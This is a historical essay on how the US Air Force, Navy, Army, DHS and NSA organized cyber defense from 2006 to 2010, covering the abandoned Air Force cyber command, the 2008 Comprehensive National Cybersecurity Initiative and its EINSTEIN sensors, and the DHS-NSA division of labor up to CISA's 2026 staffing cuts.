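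Wynne activated a provisional headquarters, Air Force Cyberspace Command (Provisional), on 18 September 2007 and expected a permanent command to replace it by 1 October 2008, according to *A Brief History of Twenty-Fourth Air Force* (Ball, 2012), the official history of the unit that eventually took on the work. Major General William Lord took charge at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the 8th Air Force had its headquarters. The service had not yet decided how large the permanent command would be or where to put it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force secretary announces provisional Cyber Command*. A planning directive of 21 December 2007 lowered the commander's rank to three stars and listed the units that would belong to the command (Ball, 2012).

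### Six missiles and a stop order

By then, the 8th Air Force was in serious trouble over its handling of nuclear weapons. At the end of August 2007, munitions loaders at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly attached six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to one of its B-52s, which flew them to Barksdale. Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about 30 hours. The Air Force had also mistakenly shipped parts for nuclear warheads to Taiwan in 2006. After an admiral reported a "gradual erosion of nuclear standards", Gates asked Wynne and Moseley to resign, and they left in June 2008.

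Their successors, Secretary Michael Donley and General Norton Schwartz, suspended work on the cyber command in August. Nextgov's *Air Force suspends Cyber Command program* (2008) reported that an internal email ordered that transfers of people and resources "shall be halted". In September a task force under James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, recommended that the 8th Air Force give up everything except bombers. At a conference from 1 to 3 October, the service's leaders decided to create a new major command for nuclear weapons and to assign cyberspace to a numbered air force within Air Force Space Command.

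Moore attributes this choice largely to generals' ranks. The new nuclear command took over Space Command's missile force, leaving Space Command with a single numbered air force, too little to justify a four-star commander. Adding a cyber force solved that problem. Schwartz also had a technical reason, since he considered space and cyber work similar and space systems relied heavily on networks.

The Air Force activated the 24th Air Force on 18 August 2009, more than ten months after the date set for the major command. The table compares Wynne's plan with the result, using Moore's account of the planning directive and Ball's figures.

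| | Major command as planned | 24th Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the service | Top level | Under Space Command |
| Commander | Four stars (November 2006), then three (December 2007) | Two stars |
| Start | By 1 October 2008 | 18 August 2009 |
| Main units | The 8th Air Force and a new numbered air force for intelligence | Three wings, for network warfare, information operations and combat communications |
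| People | Size undecided in September 2007 | 206 at headquarters and 4,388 in all (January 2011) |

### Why the plan failed

The nuclear failures did the most damage to the plan for a cyber command. They led to the departure of Wynne, who had overruled his generals in 2006 and kept the plan moving for almost two years. If he had stayed in office, a major command of some kind would probably have opened in October 2008. The failures also made his design hard to defend. The December 2007 directive, issued less than four months after the flight from Minot, would have moved the 8th Air Force and most of its units into the cyber command, which would eventually have taken the lead for "global strike". The Air Force was apparently still planning to put nuclear bombers under a headquarters focused mainly on cyberspace.

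But the failures don't explain why Donley and Schwartz didn't revive the plan in a different form. They suspended it a month before Schlesinger's task force reported, so they had doubts before anyone told them to take cyber work away from the 8th Air Force. Many of the generals who had opposed a major command in 2006 still opposed it. Schwartz told Moore he had doubted that the service was ready to "back up its rhetoric" with money and people. Creating two major commands at once would also have been difficult, and after Minot the nuclear one had priority.

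The other services suspected that the Air Force was trying to take over a mission that belonged to everyone. They were already wary because in March 2007 Moseley had proposed that the Air Force become the executive agent, or lead service, for all drones designed to fly at or above 3,500 feet. An Army general replied that his helicopters flew above 3,500 feet too, and that this did not mean they belonged to the Air Force.

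Moore started his research expecting to find a "power grab" over cyberspace but concluded that there was little evidence of one. His conclusion deserves some trust because it contradicts what he expected, but many of his witnesses had worked on the plan and had no reason to describe it as a grab. In a footnote, he quotes an unnamed senior officer who said Wynne "wanted to make a statement that cyber rightly belonged to the Air Force". Wynne said in a speech that he was not trying to control cyberspace and only wanted to keep it free, like the seas. He also called for "cyber-dominance" in that speech, so the other services had reason to doubt him.

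It is less clear that their suspicion stopped the plan. Nextgov suggested that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, might have been behind the suspension because he wanted a larger role for the Navy. Moore, who had the advantage of interviewing Schwartz, gives a more ordinary explanation, that new leaders paused an unpopular project to consult their colleagues.

A preference for a joint solution probably influenced the Air Force's leaders, but it did not require them to abandon a major command. Donley said in August 2008 that any cyber organization had to fit with Strategic Command and "the broader national security community". But Gates did not order a joint command created until June 2009, and each service still had to supply it with a component. A major command could have been the Air Force's component, just as Pacific Air Forces is for the joint command in the Pacific.

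The plan was most likely abandoned because the nuclear failures removed its sponsor and opposition within the Air Force kept anyone from reviving it. Rivalry with the other services made the plan easier to cancel, but most of the documented resistance came from Air Force generals protecting their own commands.

### The Navy and the Army

The Navy created Naval Network Warfare Command in May 2002, well before Wynne's announcement. A three-star admiral led it, and its staff were at first mainly communications specialists. The Navy's codebreakers saw an opportunity in the growing importance of networks. According to the U.S. Navy, the service disbanded the codebreakers' organization, the Naval Security Group, on 30 September 2005 and moved its parts into the network command.

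In 2006 Mullen, then head of the Navy, asked a group of officers to study what cyberspace meant for naval operations. In 2008 they recommended that the Navy create a community of cyber officers "equal in every way" to those who fought at sea or in the air. The Navy declined. Mullen and his successor, Admiral Gary Roughead, saw cyberspace as part of a larger problem of managing intelligence and information, and the codebreakers regarded cyber operations as part of their own profession.

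After Gates ordered the services to support a joint command, the Navy revived the 10th Fleet, which had coordinated the campaign against German submarines in the Second World War without ships of its own. The U.S. Navy dates the revival, and the creation of Fleet Cyber Command, to 29 January 2010. Another Navy page gives the year as 2009, which must be a mistake, because it describes the command as a response to an order Gates gave later that year. The first commander was a surface warfare officer, so the Navy, too, thought a cyber command needed a leader from a traditional fighting branch.

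The Army built its cyber capability inside its signals intelligence force. In 1998 it gave the job to a single company, which became Detachment Meade in June 2000. Only about half of the first three dozen or so people were technically qualified. The detachment grew quickly with encouragement from Keith Alexander, who ran Army intelligence before becoming NSA director, and by 2009 it was a battalion. The Army also had an information operations battalion that worked on networks, but in the mid-2000s it had only eight active-duty members, alongside about 190 contractors.

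When Gates's order arrived, the Army's intelligence command and its network command both lobbied for the new mission, which came with money and a third star. Neither got it outright, and the Army created a separate headquarters, Army Cyber Command, in October 2010. Alexander had asked the Army that year to send him its cyber forces. Andrew Hall, a retired colonel, recalls in *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025) that "we didn't know what General Alexander meant", because the Army did not have a cyber force as such.

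### Subcultures and the shape of each service's answer

*Subcultural Influence on Military Innovation* (White, 2019) examines these differences in a history of cyber doctrine in the Army, Navy and Air Force. White argues that the technology did not determine how each service would use it. Each service contains professional groups, such as codebreakers, communications officers and pilots, whose members interpret a new problem through the work they already know, which limits the alternatives they consider. The groups then bargain, and the result tends to fit the service's main mission and dominant culture. In White's view, these groups have the most influence when the problem is uncertain and leaders give little clear guidance.

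The Defense Department gave little guidance in these years. Its official dictionary had defined cyberspace since 2001, but Kuehl, quoted by Moore, reported almost universal agreement that the definition was inadequate. The Navy's codebreakers treated cyber operations as codebreaking, and the Army's work grew out of signals intelligence. The Air Force described cyberspace as somewhere to "fly and fight" and left much of the planning to aviators. White also finds that the services' doctrines became more alike once joint organizations took on a larger role, as one would expect from her argument, because joint leaders were finally telling the services what they wanted.

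White's argument explains the form of each organization better than its size or timing. The Air Force had much the same professional groups in November 2006, when it chose a major command, as in October 2008, when it chose a numbered air force instead. The leadership had changed. Wynne was a civilian who imposed his choice on reluctant generals, which doesn't look much like bargaining from below, although the generals' preference did win after he left. The Army's experience also shows that a bargain may not last. *The Organizational Determinants of Military Doctrine* (White 2023) describes four decades of largely unsuccessful Army attempts to write a lasting doctrine on information in conflict.

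### Did the rivalry help or hurt?

Some scholars who study the military think competition among the services is useful. A service that fears losing money or influence has a reason to develop something new, and civilian leaders get several options. The usual example is from the 1950s, when Air Force bombers dominated the nuclear mission. The Navy developed missiles that submarines could launch from underwater, and the country gained a nuclear force that was very hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

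The opposing view is that rival services waste years arguing about who owns a mission and buy separate versions of the same thing. This is a particular problem for networks because one service's weak security can let an intruder into another's systems, whereas a submarine missile did not depend on the Air Force's bombers working properly.

There is some evidence that the Air Force's bid pushed the other services forward. Moore observes that the Army and Navy began creating and improving cyber organizations in 2007, and suggests that the Air Force's move may have been one reason. But the Navy's network command was five years old by then, and the Army had been building its unit since 1998. The effect is clearer after Cyber Command opened, when Army leaders felt that they were behind, especially compared with the Air Force. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* reports that this strengthened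 the case for a separate Army cyber branch, but calls rivalry an incomplete explanation because the Army's solution was unlike any other service's.

The bid probably did not delay Cyber Command by much. A major command would have trained and equipped Air Force personnel but had no authority over Army or Navy networks, so it could not have replaced a joint command. While Elder and Lord were planning, the two joint headquarters that later merged into Cyber Command kept operating under Strategic Command. Gates ordered the merger eight months after the Air Force scaled down its plan, but there is no sign that he had been waiting for the Air Force to do so.

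Going ahead with the Air Force's cyber command might have caused more delay than cancelling it did. The other services feared that the Air Force would become executive agent for cyberspace, as it had for space. A large command already running in October 2008 would have given the Air Force a strong claim to the role, which the Army and Navy would surely have fought.

The bid also did little to make the department decide who should run cyber operations. Its most useful result was that the Air Force had an organization ready. The U.S. Air Force's *24th AF becomes AFCYBER* records that Strategic Command gave Cyber Command control of the 24th Air Force on 21 May 2010, the day the two joint headquarters combined to form the new command's core. The Army had no equivalent headquarters for another five months.

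Rivalry had done more harm in 1998, when the services refused to let anyone else run their networks and left JTF-CND dependent on their cooperation. They were fighting then over control of existing systems, whereas Wynne was competing to build something new. That competition gave the department more cyber forces to draw on in 2010, even though the Air Force had lost most of what it wanted. But each service raised its cyber forces in its own way, which later became an argument for creating a separate cyber service.

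## The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative of 2008

In January 2008, while the Air Force was still planning its cyber command, President George W. Bush signed a secret directive that launched the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a program of twelve projects to protect government networks. The initiative brought presidential attention and a large budget to cybersecurity and put the country's intelligence chief in charge of coordination, but it did not reorganize the military.

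### An hour in the Oval Office

Intruders attacked the Departments of State, Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security in late 2006 and early 2007, according to Wikipedia's *National Security Directive*. In slides from NIST (2009), the government's standards institute, officials justified tight deadlines for part of the program by saying that agencies were "already under attack by sophisticated adversaries".

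Mike McConnell, who oversaw all the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, took the problem to Bush. He had run the NSA in the 1990s and then worked on network defense at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor. Washingtonian's *Hacking the Bad Guys* describes how he booked an hour with the president to propose breaking into the communications of insurgents in Iraq who were planting roadside bombs. Bush agreed within 15 minutes, and McConnell used the remaining time to explain that other countries could do the same to the United States.

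McConnell told Bush that if the 9/11 attackors had successfully attacked one American bank's computers instead, the economic damage would have been ten times greater. Bush asked Henry Paulson, his Treasury Secretary and a former head of Goldman Sachs, whether this was true. Paulson said it was, and that his worst fear at Goldman had been a hacker altering a major institution's data. Bush gave McConnell 30 days to produce a plan.

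McConnell's figure was a guess about an attack nobody had carried out, and Paulson could confirm the fear but not the number. The fear had some basis. *Washingtonian* also reports that before the 2003 invasion, American planners dropped an idea for disabling Iraq's banks with a virus because the virus might have spread to the global banking system. McConnell also had a commercial interest in the subject. AFCEA's *Once Again, a Catastrophic Homeland Attack May Loom* (2010) records that by then he was back at Booz Allen and still warning about the banks.

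Shane Harris, a journalist quoted in emptywheel's *The Cyber Surge* (2009), dates the Iraq decision to May 2007. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2010), an audit of the initiative, reports that Bush ordered McConnell's review of federal network security in the same month. The work was supposed to take 30 days but took almost eight months. Senior executives from more than 20 agencies met twice a week to work out who would do what, and a White House committee then turned their work into a proposal.

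### What the directive ordered

Bush signed the directive on 8 January 2008. It is numbered both NSPD-54 and HSPD-23 because it belongs to the national security and homeland security series. The White House's *Cybersecurity Policy* (2008), the released text of the directive, gives DHS the lead in protecting "Federal systems" and requires the Secretary of Defense to support it. Its definition of Federal systems excludes the Defense Department's own networks and those that handle intelligence or military command, so the Secretary of Defense remained responsible for military networks.

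McConnell's office had to monitor the twelve projects and report to the president every quarter. Its officials told GAO that the office could not order another agency to finish anything. Intelligence officials led the planning and coordination, but other departments led most of the projects. The table groups the projects by purpose and lists the lead agencies that GAO identified.

| Purpose | Projects and lead agencies |
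|---|---|
| Guarding civilian agencies' networks | Fewer Internet connections (Office of Management and Budget, DHS); EINSTEIN 2 sensors (DHS); EINSTEIN 3 (DHS, Defense) |
| Countering spies | Linking existing cyber centers (McConnell's office); counterintelligence plan (McConnell's office, Justice); classified networks (Defense, McConnell's office); security of the supply chain (DHS, Defense) |
| Preparing for the longer term | Coordinating research (White House science office); "leap-ahead" technology (White House science office); education (DHS, Defense); deterrence (National Security Council) |
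| Helping private owners of critical infrastructure | "Project 12" (DHS) |

Many of these projects began as orders to write a document. The National Security Council, for example, had 270 days to devise a strategy for deterring attacks. Project 12, the only one devoted to privately owned infrastructure such as banks, started as a report due in 180 days. The program therefore did least about the danger that had persuaded Bush to ask for it. This was because the president can give orders to federal agencies such as the Commerce Department but not to private companies such as Goldman Sachs.

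### Fewer connections to the Internet

An intruder can get in through any connection between an agency's network and the outside world, so each one needs a sensor and someone to watch it. The government had far too many to watch. *Trusted Internet Connections (TIC) Initiative*, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, puts the number at more than 4,300 in January 2008.

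OMB had started to reduce agencies' external network connections before Bush signed the directive. Johnson's *Implementation of Trusted Internet Connections (TIC)* (2007) set a target of fifty on 20 November 2007. Agencies had cut the number to 2,758 by the start of May 2008, a drop of about 36 percent, according to Nextgov's *Agencies make dent in external IT network connections* (2008). By June, OMB had relaxed the target to fewer than 100.

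In 2009 officials switched from counting connections to counting "access points", guarded gateways that many connections can share. The slides from NIST interpret the target of "50 external connections" as 50 access points. This made technical sense because defenders care about the number of places where traffic needs inspecting. But it also made the target much easier to reach, and nobody could compare the new count with the original 4,300. Progress was still slow. Dark Reading's *Federal Agencies Lag On Internet Security* reported that, as of September 2009, none of the 23 agencies GAO examined had met all the program's requirements.

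### What the EINSTEIN sensors could detect

DHS would also put its sensors at the gateways. The first version of EINSTEIN, which DHS developed in 2003 and agencies could use voluntarily, collected only "flow records". Like entries on a telephone bill, these list which computer contacted which, when, for how long and how much data passed, but not what the data contained. A sample record in DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for EINSTEIN 2* (2008) describes a connection that lasted 45 seconds and carried 600 bytes.

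EINSTEIN 2, which became mandatory for civilian agencies, also examined content. It compared traffic with signatures, patterns that identify known attacks. One of the department's examples is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called "freepics.exe". When traffic matched a signature, the sensor saved the relevant part and alerted US-CERT, the DHS team that handled computer incidents in civilian agencies.

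If the attacker in this example renames the file "freepics2.exe", a signature looking for the old name will miss it. The assessment quotes official guidance that signatures are "largely ineffective at detecting previously unknown threats". EINSTEIN 2 therefore also built a profile of normal traffic and flagged departures from it. This can reveal a new kind of attack, but it may miss a patient spy who copies small amounts of data during office hours. EINSTEIN 2 could only raise an alarm about an attack, not stop it.

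The department assured the public that the system "does not seek or obtain the content of all electronic communications". A later summary, the White House's *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative*, describes "automatic full packet inspection" of traffic entering or leaving government networks. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a machine scanned everything and analysts saw only what had set off an alert, though this would do little to reassure people who object to automated scanning of their messages.

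EINSTEIN 3 was meant to block attacks before they did harm, and it depended much more on the NSA. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS)'s *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Initiative Three Exercise* (March 2010) describes a trial with one agency. The agency supplied a list of its Internet addresses, and its Internet provider diverted traffic to and from those addresses into a secured room on the provider's premises. There it passed through equipment that DHS owned and operated and that used technology developed by the NSA. US-CERT applied signatures, some classified, and could act against any traffic that matched them. The provider then sent the traffic on to its destination.

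The NSA's signatures were valuable because the agency spies on foreign hackers and may see a tool before any security company does. Like hacking tools, the signatures lose their value once the other side learns of them, which is presumably why DHS wanted a secured room and contractors with clearances. But even a secret signature describes something already seen, so a tool that was new to the NSA could still get through.

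The arrangement raised the question of how involved a military intelligence agency should be in monitoring civilian networks. Under the DHS plan, the NSA could receive automated alerts, but the alerts would not include the content of messages.

### The cost

The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported a budget of around $17 billion. That figure is uncertain because much of the budget was secret and the White House's later summary gives no total. According to the summary, the initiative included money for criminal investigation, intelligence collection and the protection of information within the budgets of law enforcement, intelligence and defense agencies. An estimate that counts only sensors and gateways would be far lower than one that includes a share of the NSA's spending on intelligence about foreign hackers. Estimates also vary with whether they cover one year or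 several, and whether they count what the administration requested or what Congress approved.

Congress was unhappy with the proposal for other reasons. Two Senate committees thought the money was misdirected. The House Intelligence Committee called the initiative the largest and most important in the 2009 budget, but wanted to hold back three-quarters of the funding until every member of the committee had been fully briefed.

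### Secrecy and the audit

The day after Bush signed the directive, the White House's *Distribution of NSPD-54/HSPD-23* (2008) told departments to share copies only with people who needed them, whether or not the text was classified. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained that year that "virtually everything about the initiative is highly classified", according to Aftergood's *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program* (2010).

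On 2 March 2010 the Obama administration published a short description of all twelve projects, including EINSTEIN 3 and the NSA's part in it. Howard Schmidt, the president's cybersecurity coordinator, said openness was necessary to answer legitimate questions about the role of intelligence agencies, according to International Business Times' *White House Outlines Secret IT Security Plan*. The description left out an order in the directive giving senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, 120 days to write a joint plan for using "offensive capabilities to defend U.S. information systems".

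The NSA did not release that order until June 2014, after a privacy group had pursued it for five years. Most of the text had been unclassified all along, as Aftergood pointed out in *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy* (2014). Even the paragraph on offensive capabilities was marked unclassified but for official use only. *Washingtonian* had attributed the secrecy to an offensive component authorized by Bush. The released paragraph asks only for a plan, so it cannot justify withholding the whole document, though the censored passages may contain something more sensitive.

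GAO found that secrecy was hindering the initiative. State Department officials told its auditors that the directive's classification made it harder to deal with outside organizations. The supply chain project was entirely classified, even though it could hardly succeed without the help of computer manufacturers.

The auditors also found that nobody was measuring whether the initiative made networks safer. McConnell's office tracked more than 80 targets, but these were for delivering plans and reports on time. OMB intended to measure effectiveness once the projects were in place, which would be too late to help choose between them.

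GAO thought responsibilities overlapped and were unclear, while OMB replied that every project had a designated lead. OMB was right about the projects, but the National Cybersecurity Center supported GAO's view. The directive created the center within DHS to bring together information from other agencies. Its director could require those agencies to consult one another but not to agree, and the center was still not fully operational almost two years later.

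The audit's most practical criticism was that none of the twelve projects covered verifying the identity of people who log in. OMB and the intelligence office objected that GAO was faulting the program for things it had never set out to do. That objection was fair, but the gap still mattered. Bad passwords had let the red team into the Pentagon's networks in 1997, and signature-based detection may miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

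### Did the initiative prepare the ground for Cyber Command?

Some evidence suggests that the initiative contributed to the recognition of cyberspace as a warfighting domain. Its directive describes cyberspace as an "interdependent network of information technology infrastructures". Gordon England's definition of May 2008 used almost the same words, though the directive did not call cyberspace a domain. The initiative also paid for intelligence and defense work that Cyber Command could later draw on, because the command shared a director with the NSA. Public figures do not show how much of this work the initiative paid for.

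The directive's text gives little support to a stronger claim. It did not tell the Secretary of Defense to put network attack and defense under one commander. It ordered six existing cyber centers to connect with one another, including the military task force that defended the department's networks, but left out the separate headquarters for network attack. The task force and that headquarters were still separate in October 2008, when the Pentagon discovered a serious breach of its classified networks. Gates did not order them merged until 17 months after Bush had signed the directive.

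An earlier president's interest in network security had not led to a military command either. In 1984, Ronald Reagan signed a directive on the security of computer networks at the urging of John Poindexter, an admiral on his staff. The directive set up a committee under a senior Pentagon official that could also help protect sensitive private systems. Privacy advocates attacked the directive, and GAO criticized its vague definitions.

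Bush's initiative was probably a minor cause of the decision to create Cyber Command. It made network security a routine subject for the most senior officials and strengthened the NSA, but it treated the problem mainly as one of protecting civilian agencies. Its slow progress may have helped the military's case more than its successes did. Young, who wrote *National Cyber Doctrine* (2010) while a lawyer for the House Intelligence Committee, observed that DHS lacked the Pentagon's expertise and capacity. Cyber Command was then limited to military networks, and he expected that in a crisis the government would ask it to defend other networks too.

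## Homeland Security, the NSA and the defense of civilian networks

In the 2000s, most of the government's best hackers worked for the Defense Department's NSA. DHS, which opened in March 2003, was responsible for helping to protect civilian networks but had few people with those skills. Most of the networks belonged to companies that took orders from neither agency. The Technology Liberation Front (2010), a technology policy blog, quoted Mike McConnell as writing that the federal government had the "lion's share" of the expertise while private industry owned more than 90 percent of the infrastructure.

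The government could either build up DHS until it had the necessary skill or let the NSA work outside military networks, and between 2003 and 2010 it did some of each.

### The division of 2003

DHS formed its National Cyber Security Division in June 2003, largely from offices it had taken over from other agencies. The division's head ranked several levels below the secretary. Until that year the government's main cybersecurity official had worked in the White House, and cybersecurity had therefore lost standing in the government. Richard Clarke, who held the White House post, left early in 2003, and his successor, Howard Schmidt, left that spring.

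Amit Yoran, who had co-founded a security company, took over the new division in September 2003 and resigned a year later with one day's notice. His deputy, Andy Purdy, then ran it as acting director for about two years. In July 2005 the department responded to complaints about the job's low rank by announcing a more senior post, assistant secretary, but took 14 months to fill it.

The NSA had little to do with these early departures because it was not yet much involved in civilian networks. The turnover was damaging because the division could rarely give orders to other agencies or companies. It had to persuade them, which is easier when they expect to be dealing with the same people the next year.

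### Beckstrom's resignation

Bush's directive of January 2008 added a National Cybersecurity Center to DHS. Its first director was Rod Beckstrom, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had co-written a popular book on the power of decentralized organizations. He reported directly to the secretary, so he at least had the access that Yoran had lacked.

Beckstrom resigned on 5 March 2009 in a letter to Janet Napolitano, the new secretary. Dark Reading's *NCSC director Rod Beckstrom also complains of funding issues* reported his complaint that the center had received only five weeks of funding in a year, which he blamed on DHS and the White House budget office. CRN's *Cybersecurity Head Quits Over Government Turf War* reported that he also wrote that the NSA "effectively controls DHS cyber efforts". He cited the staff the NSA had lent, the technology it had supplied and a plan to move his center to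 an NSA building at Fort Meade. eWeek quoted his refusal to "subjugate" the center to the NSA and described him as one of a series of cybersecurity chiefs who served only briefly.

Beckstrom gave two reasons for resisting. Hunton's *Director of United States National Cybersecurity Center Resigns, Citing Obstacles* quotes his view that "intelligence culture is very different than a network operations or security culture". He also saw a danger to democracy if a single organization monitored all the government's most important networks. In an interview reported in *U.S. cybersecurity head quits, citing growing role of National Security Agency* (Waterman, 2009), he added that he thought it unwise "even from a security standpoint" to make one organization responsible for securing every government network.

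Most coverage presented Beckstrom's resignation as a fight with the NSA, but his complaint about money was about his own department, DHS. SC Magazine quoted him as writing that the center "did not receive the appropriate support" from the department under Bush. An office that received five weeks' funding in a year would have failed whatever the NSA did. His argument against centralization also deserves somewhat less weight because he had believed in decentralization before he took the job. According to AFP's *Top US cybersecurity official quits* (2009), the department replied publicly that it had a "strong relationship" with the NSA, but this did not answer Beckstrom, whose complaint was roughly that the two were too close.

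### The White House review and the memorandum of 2010

Barack Obama had already ordered a 60-day review of cybersecurity policy, led by Melissa Hathaway, who had coordinated Bush's initiative for McConnell. The White House published the review on 29 May 2009. Hathaway found that many departments had overlapping responsibilities but none had enough authority to decide. Her main remedy was a coordinator in the White House. Obama promised that the government would not monitor private networks or Internet traffic, which ruled out the most ambitious role for the NSA.

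The review left DHS and the NSA with the jobs they already had. The coordinator was to answer to both the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, and could not command DHS or the Defense Department. Filling the post took almost seven months. Hathaway left in August, and in December Obama chose Schmidt, who had left the White House in 2003. Gates, who had authority over the Defense Department, ordered the creation of Cyber Command by memo less than four weeks after the review appeared.

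Gates and Napolitano made their own arrangement in late September 2010 and announced it in October, according to the University of Maryland's *DoD, DHS to align cybersecurity capabilities* (2010). The table lists the main exchanges in the *Memorandum of Agreement* (2010) between the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense.

| | From DHS | From the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
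| Leadership | A senior official at the NSA, who would also represent DHS to Cyber Command | A senior NSA official to work with the DHS one |
| Staff | Planners, technology buyers and threat analysts at the NSA | An NSA support group and a Cyber Command team at DHS's operations center |
| Legal oversight | Lawyers, privacy staff and civil liberties staff at the NSA | Lawyers and privacy staff to work with them |
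| Premises | Space and equipment at its operations center | Space and equipment at the NSA |
| Requests for help | Would consider the Defense Department's | The NSA would consider DHS's; Cyber Command would receive them |

Everyone stayed in their own chain of command, so the DHS official would have an office at the NSA but no NSA officer could give that official orders. Neither department gained any new authority, and either could withdraw with 30 days' notice. The deputy secretaries were to meet every month to keep the arrangement working.

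The bargain was sensible but weak. In an emergency, DHS would have people at the NSA who knew whom to ask, though the agency could still turn them down. DHS staff would also move to the NSA, as Beckstrom had feared, but they would work under DHS supervision with their own lawyers nearby.

### The case for the NSA

Building a second NSA inside DHS would have taken years, and there weren't enough skilled people to staff both. Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee in February 2009 that the NSA had the most cyber talent in the government, and that it had learned from its offensive work what attacks to expect. Some companies evidently agreed. A year later, The Washington Post reported that Google was arranging to get help from the NSA after intruders in China had broken into its systems.

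The NSA's spying on foreign hackers could also give early warning of an attack. The NSA can pass such warnings to a civilian agency, but people must first decide how much secret information each one can include.

That delay matters more when an attack moves quickly. Young, the House Intelligence Committee lawyer, argued that officials facing an attack on the economy or on military supply lines would have little time to consult the National Security Council, and that security operations could not wait for civilian agencies to catch up. He thought giving Cyber Command the lead in setting security practices for critical networks was risky but perhaps the most viable choice for the near future. But he also thought the military's role in network operations was already too large and that of civilian agencies too small, and he warned against removing human judgment from decisions for the sake of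 speed.

The case for putting the NSA in charge is stronger on knowledge than on the ordinary work of defense, because the agency had no more power than DHS to make the Commerce Department or a water company install a patch. Its director, Keith Alexander, also told a security conference in April 2009 that the NSA did not want to run cybersecurity for the whole government.

### The case for Homeland Security

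Protecting a network requires monitoring its traffic, and civilian traffic includes the private messages of people under no suspicion. In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that Bush had let the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. Anyone who objected to that program had reason to object when the NSA offered to inspect email for viruses. Congress and the courts can scrutinize an open civilian program more easily than a secret one, though civilian control would not remove the risk to privacy, since DHS has its own law enforcement agencies.

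Companies also had reason to prefer a civilian partner. A telephone company that shared data with the NSA risked lawsuits, as AT&T had discovered after 2005, and a company with customers abroad risked losing them. This preference mattered because the government could not secure privately owned networks unless their owners told it about break-ins.

The most serious objection was that an agency responsible for both spying and protection would sometimes have to choose between them. In 2006 NIST approved a method the NSA had promoted for generating random numbers used in encryption. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had done this, which an agency responsible only for protection would have had no motive to do. NIST then told people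 to stop using the method.

The arguments for the NSA and for DHS were more compatible than the dispute between the officials who made them suggested. The NSA's advantages are reasons for it to supply knowledge, while the arguments for DHS are mainly about who should be in charge. Civilian control with NSA help was therefore the right design, and the memorandum came close to it. That design required a civilian department strong enough to use the NSA's help and sometimes to refuse it.

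### "Cyberspace is not a war zone"

Lynn's 2010 article, which called cyberspace a new domain of warfare, also raised the possibility of using the NSA's defenses beyond ".gov", beginning with companies that make weapons. Branch recounts in *What's in a Name?* that officials in other agencies learned of the domain claim from the article and immediately protested.

DHS responded publicly on 14 February 2011, when *Wired* published *A Civil Perspective on Cybersecurity* by Jane Holl Lute, the department's deputy secretary, and Bruce McConnell, a senior counselor there (not the former intelligence chief of the same surname). Lute and McConnell (2011) rejected the "drumbeat of war" and called cyberspace "fundamentally a civilian space", comparing it to a library, a marketplace and a school yard. They accepted that soldiers properly protected the military's part of cyberspace, but said that part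 was small.

They called the NSA an essential participant, but argued that no single organization could secure a mostly private world or should try to. Expertise was spread across industry, law enforcement and other countries, which contradicted the other McConnell's claim that the government had most of it. They didn't want to leave security to the market either, because companies had too little incentive to write secure software. They called for a national conversation about the hardest question, which was when the government should actively defend privately owned systems.

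Branch thinks the word "domain" gave the Defense Department a rhetorical advantage in this argument. The sea and the air carry civilian traffic and are still warfighting domains, so calling cyberspace civilian does not refute the military's claim. Lute and McConnell themselves called cyberspace "a new domain of human activity." Branch is logically right, but their essay made a narrower point that this objection does not refute. The military's need to fight in cyberspace did not determine who should protect a bank, just as the Navy's right to fight at sea does not put it in charge of inspecting cargo ships.

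Branch goes further and argues that domain language helped the military take on a larger role relative to civilian agencies. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, DHS, which spoke of "critical infrastructure", concentrated on protecting election systems. Cyber Command, whose mission was to operate "in cyberspace", reportedly cut off Internet access at a Russian organization on the day of the 2018 elections. But DHS had no authority to attack a Russian network whatever vocabulary it used, so the example doesn't show how much of the difference was due to language rather than law.

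### Did the contest slow the military?

The contest with DHS did little to delay the military in recognizing cyberspace as a warfighting domain. DHS did not exist until almost six years after Eligible Receiver, and it never had authority over the Defense Department's own networks. Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command three months after Beckstrom resigned, when the argument about the NSA was most intense.

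The dispute may have helped delay the command's opening from October 2009 to May 2010. Senators considering Alexander's nomination wanted to know what the command would do inside the United States, and the confirmation took months. Even if the dispute caused the whole delay, it accounts for only seven months out of almost 13 years. The dispute had more effect on what the command could do, because Gates confined the command to military networks.

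Civilian defense suffered more, though the NSA was only partly to blame. DHS had trouble keeping leaders before the NSA became involved, and its own officials helped keep Beckstrom's center short of resources. The NSA's strength probably made weak civilian defenses easier to tolerate, since the White House had less reason to pay for other experts when it could borrow them from Fort Meade. Before 2015, intruders copied background-check records from the Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency whose network DHS was responsible for helping to protect.

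### The division of labor in late 2026

The formal division of responsibility has changed little since 2010. Cyber Command defends military networks and operates against foreign adversaries. Since 2018, DHS's share of the work has belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks and advises the owners of critical infrastructure. Companies still defend their own networks. In *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026), Emerson Brooking, who used to work on cyber policy at the Pentagon, says many people wrongly believed the Defense Department was responsible for defending all American networks.

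CISA is much weaker than it was two years ago. Nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the staff, have left since Donald Trump returned to office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Trump has resented the agency since its first director vouched for the security of the 2020 election. His administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget, and Congress cut about $300 million. The proposed budget for 2027 would give it about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025.

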